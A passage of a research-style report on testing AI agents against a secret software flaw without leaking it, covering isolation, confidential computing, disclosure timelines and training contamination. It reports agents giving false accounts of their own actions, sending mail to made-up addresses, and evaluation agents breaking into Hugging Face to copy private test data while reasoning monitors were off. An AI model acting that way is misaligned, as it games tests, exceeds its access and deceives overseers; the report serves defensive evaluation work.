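GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, scored within 0.007 of Claude Opus 5 on attack and had the highest repair score. Kimi K3, also open-weight, scored nearly as well on attack but lower on repair. Heldt and colleagues don't list which of their models are open-weight, so anyone planning a local test would need to check that the exact version they want, such as Qwen3.8 Max, is available to download.

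The ranking at the top means little because each score averages only nine or ten partial-credit results and the harnesses differ. GLM-5.3 also lacks one result that Opus 5 has. Its attack average would be 0.534 if it had scored zero there and 0.634 if it had received full marks, so that result alone could put it above or below Opus 5.

Safeguards may have lowered some of the closed models' attack scores. Heldt and colleagues left provider-blocked runs out of their cryptographic tests, but they don't mention doing the same for the nonpublic environments, so refusals could explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. Even the open-weight models ran behind hosted APIs, and a laboratory's own installation might perform differently. The scores also don't include Anthropic's covered models, which are its most capable.

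Even so, the results are good enough to make local testing worthwhile. An attacker can download GLM-5.3 too, and use it without a provider watching, so its ability to exploit Ferrybox matters in its own right. But a hospital can't use GLM-5.3's score to predict what the newest Claude model would do.

### Protected hardware on someone else's premises

A laboratory that can't afford a machine that can run Kimi K3 can rent one, but the company that operates it can normally read its memory. Confidential computing can prevent this by running the model in an enclave, a protected environment whose memory the processor encrypts so that neither the operator nor other software on the machine can read it.

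Before sending the Ferrybox files, the researcher's software requests an attestation from the enclave. This is a statement, signed with a key built into the hardware, that contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the software the enclave has loaded. The researcher's software checks that the signature is valid and that the fingerprint matches the expected one. If so, it encrypts the files so that only this enclave can decrypt them.

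A valid attestation proves that genuine protected hardware loaded a particular program, but not that the program keeps data private. If the program copies every prompt to a log outside the enclave, the fingerprint will still match. Somebody therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it produces a program with that fingerprint. The researcher also has to trust the chipmaker's design, even though academics have repeatedly bypassed such protections, often with physical access to the machine.

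The fingerprint may not cover the model's weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in enclaves, separately publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights and ties the server to it. The customer's software checks on every request that the server is using those weights. Tinfoil wrote in February that it had not seen any other host offer this, though it is not a neutral judge of its competitors.

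Who checks the attestation also matters. Google's technical brief on its Private AI Compute system, quoted in noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, describes a check against "internal reference values". By that description, Google does the checking, and a customer would have to trust Google's result. In Anthropic's design, developed with the security company Pattern Labs, a keyserver checks whether an environment is trustworthy. Anthropic has said it is exploring versions in which other parties would validate the code and run their own keyservers. Until that happens, a customer who distrusts Anthropic gains little from the design, although it protects against an intruder or a single dishonest employee.

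As of late 2026, no developer of a closed frontier model appears to offer an API with an attestation that customers can check themselves, so confidential computing is mainly useful to researchers running open-weight models on rented hardware.

In principle, a developer could encrypt its model's weights so that only an approved enclave could open them, and the evaluator could encrypt the test the same way. The model would attempt the Ferrybox task inside the enclave, without the developer seeing the test or the evaluator seeing the weights. With customer-held storage, by contrast, the provider's ordinary machines still process readable text. But the developer would want its misuse filters in the enclave, and the evaluator would need to know exactly what those filters could send out. Both sides would therefore have to inspect the same code and agree on it before the test.

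### Proving which model answered

In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that might seem to solve the same problem. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a provider that commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short piece of data that lets someone verify a computation without repeating it or seeing all of its inputs.

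According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a laboratory can publish a fingerprint of its model without revealing the weights. This protects the developer's secret, but the provider still runs the model on the prompt, so it would still receive the Ferrybox source code in readable form. FlashProve establishes which computation the provider ran but does not limit what the provider can read or keep.

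Such a proof would give evaluators one of the benefits of a local model, a fixed and known version. *AViD Workshop 2026* gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a running model is the one that outsiders evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply. A proof could also support a paper's claim that a particular model wrote the Ferrybox exploit.

FlashProve is too slow for routine use. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If that is a multiple of the computing time, one hour of model work would take three or four days to prove. Сизов adds that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it. Pal and colleagues argue that methods for hiding a prompt from the host can also allow verification with little computation. Such a system would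 be much more useful to a researcher with an unpublished vulnerability.

### How an agent can leak a flaw from any machine

If the researcher runs GLM-5.3 in the laboratory and gives the agent the usual tools and an internet connection, the agent can disclose the Ferrybox flaw even though no AI provider is involved.

An agent that gets stuck may paste a whole error message into a web search, including function names and the length of the overflow. Downloading a package reveals less, but the registry's operator can see which libraries the agent requests and from which address. Requests for exploit-writing tools alongside a Ferrybox component strongly suggest that someone is working on an exploit for Ferrybox. If the agent guesses a package name that an attacker has registered, the test machine may run the attacker's code, which could then read the exploit stored there.

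Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. An MCP server can run on the researcher's machine or on someone else's, and the agent's requests look much the same either way. If an agent sends the faulty file to a remote server for code analysis, that server's operator receives the flaw. If the harness sends error reports to its maker, it also continues to do so when the model is local. The agent could even make the flaw public by describing it in an issue on a public code host.

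Data can leak without an attacker or a disobedient model. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested how agents handle sensitive data during ordinary work. They designed 12 tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, processing a refund or writing public help pages from internal records. Nobody tried to trick the agents, although one simulated customer was pushy. Three agents attempted each task ten times in each institute's own test environment, for a total of 720 runs.

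Between 15% and 58% of the agents' runs met every criterion for correctness and safety, depending on the agent, the institute and the set of tasks. The agents usually met most of the criteria (at least 74% for correctness and 80% for safety), but a single failure can be enough to leak a secret.

One task closely resembles the end of a Ferrybox test. The agent had to query a database of vulnerabilities, create public issues for them and write a public summary report. The material it encountered included credentials, internal network addresses and details of exploits. In the Korean institute's runs, all three agents met at least 97% of the correctness criteria, but only one run in ten was fully safe. A researcher who checked only whether the agent had finished the report would have missed the safety failures.

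The agents' reports of their own actions were also unreliable. One recognised that it must not tell a customer about internal risk flags, told the customer about them, and then reported that it hadn't. Others claimed to have completed steps that don't appear in the record. In several runs, the agent sent a welcome email to an address it had made up, with a plausible but wrong domain name, without looking up the real one. If an agent guessed the Ferrybox maintainers' address in the same way, it might send the vulnerability report to a stranger.

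These percentages don't predict how often an agent would leak the Ferrybox flaw. Baek and colleagues don't name the models, and they deliberately placed secrets where the agents would find them. Results also varied by task. The safest agent met every safety criterion in at least 98% of runs on the Singapore institute's tasks, but in only 53 to 60% on the Korean ones. Still, a security test also gives an agent a secret and tools, and telling it to be discreet is evidently a weak safeguard.

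### Secret tests as a target

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows that a secret test can leak even if its owner never runs it. OpenAI's agents, which were being tested on how well they could exploit software, broke in to look for solutions to the test tasks.

Hugging Face stores both public and private datasets, including material for evaluating AI. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent downloaded a 16-megabyte private archive belonging to CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce vulnerabilities. The agent then uploaded an encrypted copy to a public dataset. Another agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, apparently in readable form. A third read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models.

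The owners of this material had only stored it on a platform that somebody else's agents reached. The same could happen to the Ferrybox exploit if the researcher kept it in a private repository there, even if every test had run on a disconnected machine. Encrypting the files before upload and keeping the key elsewhere would prevent most of the harm.

Hard tests seem to provoke this behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. In a later test, adding the instructions and harness from its public product cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. A researcher who removes safeguards to get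 a more accurate score for Ferrybox therefore needs stronger isolation, and should first confirm that the task has a solution.

OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the main intrusion ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. Software that monitors the models' written reasoning would have alerted OpenAI's security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it wasn't running on these evaluations.

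### Controls for the test environment

The safest default is to give the agent no outbound network connection. This is practical with a local model because the model, the harness and Ferrybox can all run on machines that connect only to each other. The agent also shouldn't have any passwords or keys that the task doesn't require.

The researcher should test the isolation before adding the flaw. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes a case reported by Anthropic in which a hacking exercise run by another company had live internet access, although the instructions called it an offline simulation, and the models reached the systems of real organisations. Siddik recommends listing every tool, credential and outbound route, trying each route before the run, and deciding in advance who can stop the test. For Ferrybox, that could mean starting the agent's environment with a harmless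 program and checking that a web request, a name lookup and an upload all fail from inside it.

If the task needs a connection, an allowlist can permit a few addresses and block the rest. The researcher should record the reason for each address, so that colleagues can review the list and a later paper can describe it. Public code hosts need extra scrutiny, because a connection that allows downloads may also allow uploads. With a hosted model, the researcher also has to switch off any web search that runs on the provider's machines, since the laboratory's firewall can't block it.

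Local copies of dependencies remove most of the remaining reasons to connect to the internet. The researcher can do a trial run with a public flaw, note which packages and documentation the agent requests, and download them before the real test. A local package server that fetches missing items on demand still connects to the internet, so it should serve only what it already holds. Baek and colleagues ran local versions of most of their tools, including a code-hosting service. The messaging service Slack was hard to imitate, so they connected to a real workspace, where users could see whatever the agents posted. A Ferrybox test should leave out a tool like that.

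Finally, someone should review the logs before anything, including the logs themselves, leaves the test environment. The reviewer needs the network records and the exact content of each tool call, because the agent's summary may be wrong. Searching for Ferrybox's function names and fragments of the exploit is a good start, but it will miss text that the agent has encoded or paraphrased. Any language model used in the review should also run locally. The review can't undo a leak, but a researcher who finds one can contact the maintainers that day instead of waiting for the test to finish.

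## Reporting the vulnerability and publishing the results

Testing in isolation can keep the Ferrybox flaw secret, but the hospitals stay vulnerable until they install a patch, and the maintainers can't write one until somebody tells them about the flaw. A researcher who also wants to use the flaw as a test has to decide whether to report it before or after testing. Publishing the results can also help attackers, even if the paper never names the software.

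### From report to announcement

Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, describes the usual order of coordinated disclosure. Somebody discovers a flaw and reports it to the vendor or project, which responds. The two sides agree on a fix and a communications plan, then announce the flaw publicly. Until the announcement, the flaw is under embargo, meaning only a small group of trusted parties may know about it.

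The researcher first has to find the right people to tell. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, a reporter normally writes to the maintainers of the affected part, copies in the kernel's security team and stays off the public mailing lists. A good report on Ferrybox would identify the function with the missing length check and include a scan that triggers the overflow and a suggested patch. It might also suggest a mitigation for hospitals until a fix is available, such as accepting scans only from known senders.

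The maintainers then reproduce the crash, work out which versions are affected, and test that the patched program still handles ordinary documents. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells them that a report is "a head start", not a breach. If nobody answers the report, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which may know another way to reach the project.

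Once the disclosure window ends, the researcher may publish even if there is no patch. This can hurt users, but without a deadline a vendor could put off the fix indefinitely. Before AI agents, vendors met most deadlines. Project Zero (2019), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, reported that vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch.

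### Report first or test first

Testing the agents before reporting the flaw keeps it unpublished throughout the test. The maintainers can't spoil the experiment by releasing a fix early, and the researcher has time to repeat failed runs. The agents may also produce a better exploit or patch to send with the report.

This makes the hospitals wait longer for a patch. If the researcher tests for 45 days and the maintainers then need 40 days to write the patch, the hospitals wait 85 days instead of 40. The danger of the delay depends on how likely an attacker is to find the flaw independently, which nobody knows for a program like Ferrybox. At an assumed 5% a month, the extra 45 days add about a 7% chance that an attacker finds it, and at 30% a month they add about 41%.

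Reporting the vulnerability before testing the agent starts the repair immediately, but it lets other people set the timetable. Within days, the maintainers may put the fix in a public repository, where an agent with a network connection could download it. A researcher rushing to finish before the fix is public may also start with a harness that isn't ready and waste runs.

However, a public patch doesn't spoil the test if the model finished training before the patch came out and the agent is isolated. The researcher could report Ferrybox, wait for the patch and then test that model without sending its provider anything secret. The flaw would be public by then, but still new to the model. The researcher would also know more about its history than about that of a flaw taken from the CVE catalogue.

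Waiting for a patch requires a model that stays the same, so a local one suits this plan best. The plan doesn't help when someone needs the result before a patch exists, for instance to decide whether to release a new model. Even after the patch is released, hospitals that install updates late remain exposed to any exploit that leaks from the test.

Heldt and colleagues don't give dates for their private reports, so it isn't clear whether they reported before or after testing, or whether testing delayed any report.

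Reporting first seems the better default for most evaluators. The researcher can prepare the harness and graders on public flaws beforehand, then start the secret runs on the day of the report if they can't wait for the patch. A short test before reporting is easier to defend than a long one, but it should stop if an agent finds the Ferrybox flaw without being told where to look. An attacker with the same model could then probably find it too, and the maintainers need to know that.

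### Whether the model provider counts as a third party

An evaluator who finds a vulnerability and tests the agent on it before telling anyone is not bound by an embargo. If the evaluator has already reported it, or learned of it from someone else, they may have agreed to share it only with certain people, and sending it to a model provider could break that agreement.

Red Hat's policy limits embargoed information to people who need to know it and forbids sharing it with a third party without the originator's permission. Even the flaw's existence is typically secret. A model provider is a separate company, so under a literal reading of the policy, a Red Hat employee would need that permission before pasting an embargoed report into a hosted model.

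Red Hat presumably also uses outside companies for some of its computing, and nobody asks a reporter's permission to store an email. Using an AI provider is comparable if it only processes the text and nobody there can read it, but less so with an ordinary API account, whose logs staff may read. In any case, permission is easy to get. The researcher can add a sentence to the report naming the provider and stating how long it will store the text, then wait for the maintainers to agree.

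Some embargo rules also limit the purposes for which details can be shared. An older version of the Linux kernel documentation allowed the security team to share embargoed information with trusted individuals "in order to develop a fix". That wording arguably covers asking a model to repair the flaw, but it doesn't cover measuring how well the model attacks it. Similarly, members of linux-distros, a closed mailing list where operating-system vendors coordinate their patches, may share details only as far as needed to fix their own systems. The list has also long capped embargoes at 14 days.

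CERT/CC's list of parties to notify includes vendors, coordinators and databases, but not companies that only run the model for a benchmark. Unless the maintainers have agreed otherwise, it is safest to assume that such a company is a third party.

A vulnerability could also enter training data through a bug-bounty platform, which passes researchers' reports to companies that pay for them. In February 2026 researchers asked whether HackerOne, one of the largest platforms, was using their reports to train its AI products. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, replied that HackerOne didn't train generative models on researchers' submissions or let its model suppliers do so. Her reply didn't address other kinds of model, such as one that sorts reports by severity. The company that receives the report may also use an AI service, so a researcher who needs to keep the flaw out of training data has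 to ask both the platform and the company.

### When the maintainers treat the flaw as public

The Linux kernel's maintainers have largely abandoned embargoes for flaws found with AI. Under the kernel documentation, anyone who used AI assistance to identify a bug "must treat it as public". According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, the maintainers introduced the rule with Linux 7.1 because several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time.

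*Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes the current procedure. The reporter posts the fix on the public lists, with a description that leaves out how to exploit the bug, and sends the report and the reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the bug) to the maintainers privately. Posting the fix publicly lets automated tests and reviewers check it before anyone merges it. A private patch would miss these checks. Even for other bugs, the maintainers usually keep a report private for no more than seven days.

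The rule covers bugs found with AI, so it doesn't literally apply when a person finds a kernel flaw and only later uses it to test an agent. But if the agent found the flaw, the evaluator has almost no time to test in secret. Only the reproducer stays private, because the kernel's maintainers don't allow reproducers on the public lists for any bug with a possible security impact.

One kernel developer objected to the idea in the mailing list thread *Documentation*, accepting that anyone could in theory find such a bug but arguing that immediate disclosure draws far more attention to something few people knew about. This objection seems stronger for Ferrybox than for Linux. Many researchers point AI agents at the kernel, so two of them may well find the same bug on the same day. Ferrybox is used only by hospitals and probably gets less attention, so a public fix might be what first alerts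 attackers that the program is worth examining.

### Shorter windows

Other organisations are keeping embargoes but shortening them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets new deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. The deadline is 30 days instead of 90 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and 45 days for all others. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days, down from 30. Once there is a patch, it will wait 30 days, down from 45, before publishing full technical details.

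Anthropic gives two reasons. Models can now help write fixes, which can make repairs faster, and when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic says it is already seeing more rediscovery, though it gives no rate there. It makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require changing a technical standard. Ferrybox might qualify for the first exception if hospitals can install updates only during planned downtime.

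The new deadlines don't cover AI findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to them. This matters to an evaluator whose agent finds dozens of possible flaws during a test, because someone has to review each one before its status is clear.

Project Zero is changing its policy more gradually. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the team would publish every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. Under the old policy, the team waited up to 30 more days after a patch to give users time to install it. Silvanovich argues that this delay no longer helps, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately.

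| Reporter | Earlier window | New window | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, high and critical severity | 90 days | 30 days | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days | 1 January 2027 |
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a patch | 90 days in total | 13 November 2026 |
| Project Zero | 90 days in total | 60 days | 2 February 2027 |
| Project Zero | 60 days | 30 days | 3 January 2028 |

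These policies bind only the organisations that wrote them, so a university researcher can still offer the Ferrybox maintainers a 90-day disclosure deadline. But if Anthropic or Project Zero finds the same flaw independently, its deadline will probably expire first, so an evaluator can't count on a test set staying secret for the full 90 days.

### The PHP flaws and the wider circle

A short deadline is difficult to meet when many people need to prepare before a fix is announced. In 2026 the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a serious flaw in PHP, a language that runs much of the web. Another firm, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one. The response took two months. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the five-stage plan that OpenAI developed from the experience.

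First, the maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, using frontier models to look for ways around it. They then give a head start to organisations that have to adapt the fix or protect customers, such as hosting companies, and after that to governments. As the release approaches, the maintainers tell a wider group of distributors and operators. After the release, they publish guidance and help users install the patch.

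OpenAI's plan doesn't set a fixed deadline, and Anthropic's doesn't assume two months of preparation. The plans are compatible, because Anthropic allows exceptions and OpenAI's plan is for flaws in very widely used software. But they address the same danger in different ways. A shorter window limits how long a flaw has to stay secret, whereas early warnings protect more users but require telling more people about the flaw.

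OpenAI acknowledges that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability" and plans to give each participant only the information their job requires. It is also asking maintainers and operators how to weigh broad early notice against the risk of a leak. If Ferrybox used a similar process, the researcher could control the terms of one API account but not which AI tools twenty hospital suppliers used.

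### How small a hint is enough

Cohttp is a library that programs written in OCaml use to send and receive web traffic. Versions before 6.3.0 contain a directory traversal flaw, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-82481*. In directory traversal, an attacker puts special sequences in a web address to reach files outside the folder the server is meant to share.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and core maintainer of the OCaml compiler, reports that a website began receiving requests that tried traversal sequences within about ten minutes of developers sharing a patch for discussion (quoted in Willison, 2026). He took this as a sign that automated programs were watching public repositories. He may be right, but attackers send traversal requests to websites all the time, so the timing alone doesn't prove that these came from someone who had read the patch.

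Madhavapeddy's own experiment is more worrying. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the finding that agents could locate the exploit when Madhavapeddy knew only "roughly what it was about". An attacker with the same rough idea could have found and used the exploit well before the public patch. But this is a single case, and directory traversal is a familiar type of flaw that can occur in only a few places in a web library, so agents might need a much better hint to find a subtler one.

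According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Madhavapeddy concludes that open-source projects need to patch and release faster. But a fast release doesn't reach everyone. After the developers had fixed the flaw in cohttp 6.3.0, Debian's record still listed all of its packaged versions as vulnerable, including those in its stable releases.

The case shows that evaluators can leak a vulnerability without sharing an exploit. A researcher who writes "still waiting for the Ferrybox people to fix their length checks" in a group chat may already have revealed enough for someone else to find the flaw.

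### What maintainers say about the deadlines

Vendors told Project Zero that an immediate change could harm users, since it would make unfixed flaws public before companies had improved their procedures. They also feared that staff would fix a minor flaw that had a deadline before a severe one that didn't. And some vendors might give up on the deadline if they had no chance of meeting it. Silvanovich's gradual schedule is a response to these concerns.

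Volunteer maintainers have less capacity to handle reports than large vendors. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, stopped paying bug bounties in February 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Reports have since become much better but no less frequent. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that assessing each one takes hours to days, and longer for the better ones. Many are duplicates, and few contain fixes.

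Stenberg adds that fixing a vulnerability is usually quick once the developers have confirmed it. If this is typical, a model that writes patches speeds up the shortest part of the job. Developers may benefit more from Anthropic's other promises, which are to include guidance for confirming each finding and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

Checking findings carefully before reporting them also shifts work away from maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 verified private reports for six projects. In Patch the Planet, the OpenAI programme behind Calif's PHP finding, security engineers also review findings first, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026).

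There is evidence of a backlog. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by late November Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the rest may be recent, and others may have patches that Anthropic hasn't confirmed. Still, it would be optimistic to expect most maintainers to get their patch times down to 30 days within weeks.

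Filippo Valsorda, a former lead of the Go programming language's security team, draws a different conclusion from the same overload. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that attackers can now get the same findings by running a model themselves, so keeping reports confidential protects users much less than it did. Writing for Red Hat, Fox (2026) defends the older approach in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, arguing that the speed of AI is no reason to override a process built on people and trust.

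An evaluator's results bear on this disagreement. If seven agent systems all fail to exploit the Ferrybox flaw even with hints, secrecy is probably still protecting the hospitals. If several find it unaided, Valsorda's argument applies and a long embargo mostly delays the patch. The evaluator should therefore share such results with the maintainers during the embargo, before the paper is published.

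### A provider's log and the disclosure deadline

A provider's ordinary 30-day log used to expire well before a 90-day disclosure deadline. If the researcher reports Ferrybox on 4 January 2027 and runs the test that day, the provider should delete the log on 3 February. The log would hold the secret for only the first third of a 90-day window, which would end on 4 April, but for all of a 30-day window, which would end the day the log is deleted.

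Every rerun creates a new log entry with its own 30-day retention period. The table shows the number of days on which at least one copy exists while the flaw is still secret, assuming that no patch appears early and the provider flags nothing for longer storage.

| Test runs after the report | 90-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 30 days | 30 days |
| Days 0 and 20 | 50 days | 30 days |
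| Days 0, 20 and 60 | 80 days | 30 days |

With the shorter window, the flaw is both stored and secret for at most 30 days, compared with 80 in the worst case here, so the log is no more dangerous in absolute terms. But automatic deletion no longer protects the secret during any part of the window. Only an arrangement that prevents storage, or a local model, can do that.

The log also stays sensitive after the announcement. If the maintainers release a patch on day 25 and the researcher follows Anthropic's practice of waiting another 30 days, the technical details appear on day 55. A rerun on day 20 would leave a finished exploit in the log until day 50, while some hospitals had not yet installed the patch.

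Training would expose a session later than logging would, and the delay depends on the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 with a documented training-data cutoff of August 2025, five to six months earlier. If a mistake put the January Ferrybox session into the training data of a model with the same gap, that model would appear in June or July 2027. The 30-day and 90-day windows would both have ended by then, so the mistake would cause contamination but probably not premature disclosure.

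The gap between a model's training cutoff and its release can be much smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out on 17 February 2026 with a listed cutoff of January 2026, a gap of 17 to 47 days. On that schedule, a model trained on the Ferrybox session could appear between 21 January and 20 February 2027. Customers might then have the model for up to ten weeks before the flaw became public under a 90-day disclosure window, compared with about two weeks under a 30-day window. A shorter window therefore reduces this risk, though the risk arises only if the provider trains on the session by mistake soon after it takes place and releases the model quickly.

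### What to leave out of the paper

Researchers can avoid most of the danger by waiting to publish until the flaw is patched. But results about AI models become outdated within months, so some will want to publish while a flaw is still secret. Heldt and colleagues did this but withheld the files that would reveal the flaws.

They also label the environments with letters and the weakness types as "Group 1" to "Group 4". The cohttp case shows why both labels matter. If a paper described "a memory error in a program that hospitals use to exchange scans", an attacker could list the few programs that fit and set an agent to work on each. The attacker could learn very little from "environment B, Group 2".

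These labels make the paper less useful to defenders. Attack scored higher in some of the four groups and repair in others, but readers can't learn which kinds of weakness are hard to repair, which is one of the most practical findings such a study could provide.

Withholding the files also limits what other scientists can check. Heldt and colleagues released anonymised scores and the scripts that analyse them, so anyone can recompute the tables and easily find a mistake in the averages. But outsiders cannot rerun an exploit or inspect the programs that graded it, so they would not easily notice if a grader had accepted a broken patch.

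They also published hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Even a tiny change to a file produces a different hash. If the researcher publishes the hash of the Ferrybox grader now and releases the grader after the patch, readers can confirm that nobody altered it in between, although the hash doesn't prove that the grader was good.

A hash can reveal which file it came from if that file is already public. Anyone could download the source code of a hundred hospital programs, hash every file and look for a match. The researcher can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and revealing that string only when the file is released.

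Heldt and colleagues partly fill this gap by inviting researchers to request access to the environments and offering to help them repeat the full study, subject to safeguards. However, each researcher given access learns about the flaws, and repeating the test on a hosted model sends the flaws to a provider again. The access agreement should therefore specify which models and accounts researchers may use.

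*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) adopted similar rules for a test of prompts that defeat AI safeguards. It withholds the exact prompts, templates and code, and shares the evidence only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. No single patch makes the prompts harmless, so the need for secrecy has no natural end. The Ferrybox researcher has less reason to withhold evidence permanently, because a patch can fix the vulnerability.

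The agents' logs need care even after a patch. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) showed that logs developers share publicly can contain secrets that other people can recover. A log from the Ferrybox test might also reveal a second, unreported flaw.

Once the advisory is public, the researcher has to decide how much of the test to release. Future models can learn the original flaw from the advisory, so withholding the first exploit does little to protect the test. It may be worth withholding the additional exploits that the grader uses. Otherwise, future agents could learn to block only those exploits and pass the test with a patch that leaves the program vulnerable.

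### Evaluators' policies and legal duties

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for independent AI evaluations, requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during their work. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is one attempt to meet this requirement. Transluce generally tells the affected developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may withhold some attack examples to check the fix against examples the developer hasn't seen.

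The policy defines security vulnerabilities as flaws in AI systems. That definition would exclude a bug that an agent finds in Ferrybox during a test, even though hospitals would need to know about it. An evaluator of security agents should therefore also have rules for reporting bugs in the software the agents attack.

Confidentiality agreements can also interfere with reporting. Transluce warns that an agreement with a developer who grants it special access may prevent it from following its own policy, though it will try to keep to the policy's spirit. Before signing such an agreement, an evaluator could insist on an exception for reporting flaws in other people's software. Without that exception, a researcher who found a new Ferrybox flaw with an unreleased model might need the model developer's permission to warn the maintainers.

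The law rarely requires an evaluator to report a flaw. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, with a first warning within 24 hours. This duty doesn't normally apply to an independent researcher or to a company that only hosts the model. It could apply to a commercial supplier of Ferrybox if somebody stole the exploit from the test and used it.

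China's rules can affect the test itself. Since September 2021, they have forbidden people from giving undisclosed vulnerabilities to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who sent the Ferrybox flaw to a model hosted in the United States might break that rule. Companies must also report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. A Chinese model host that also sold a product containing Ferrybox might have to report the flaw, though it is unclear whether a company has "learned" of a flaw if nobody there has read the API log containing it.

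## Whether a leak through training can be detected

Customers can't inspect a provider's training data, so a researcher who wants to know whether the Ferrybox session was included has to infer it from what later models can do. Most tests for this detect text that a model can reproduce, but a model can use information about a flaw without reproducing the text it came from.

### From a prompt to a model's knowledge

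A stored conversation has to pass through several stages before it can affect a model. First, a person or an automated rule has to select it for training. A provider with a huge supply of conversations may select only a small fraction of them, so it may never train on a given session even if it is allowed to.

Filters then remove some of the text, which may include duplicates, personal details and low-quality writing. A provider might also remove working exploits so that its models don't output them. Some conversations may enter training only as a grade or a rewritten version. A grade on the Ferrybox session could make the next model better at writing exploits without teaching it anything about Ferrybox.

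The next factor is how many times the file would appear in the training set. In the 200-step run described earlier, 190 requests contained the faulty file. If the provider stored every request separately and kept near-duplicates, that single test would add 190 copies. If the provider removed near-duplicates, one copy might remain.

During training, the model predicts each next piece of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct one slightly more likely. A single copy of the Ferrybox file causes one small adjustment among a vast number.

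Models are much more likely to recite text that is repeated in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models generate a sequence that appears ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appears once. For *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inserted chosen passages into the training of small open models, which needed a non-trivial number of repetitions before they could recite a passage. However, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that larger models memorise more, so today's largest models may memorise more from one exposure than the models researchers can afford to train.

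### Reciting the code and learning the idea

An attacker needs to know that the Ferrybox import function trusts the length the sender declares, and doesn't need to extract the source code from a model, especially if the code is public. A model could learn about the flaw without being able to reproduce a single line of the session.

A model can also memorise a text and still fail to answer simple questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found that this could happen when they trained models on invented biographies that each appeared in only one wording. When they added reworded versions, the models could answer the questions.

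Rewording also hides material from filters that look for matching strings of words. In an experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite, training on rephrased test questions that got past these filters lifted a model with 13 billion parameters to GPT-4's level.

An agent's session contains information about the same flaw in many forms. On Ferrybox, it might include the agent's first suspicion, a crash report, several failed exploits with explanations, a working exploit and a patch. If most of this got through the filters, the next model would be more likely to learn the idea from it than from many copies of the source file. That model might then find the flaw easily and still fail every test of whether it can recite the text.

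### Completion probes

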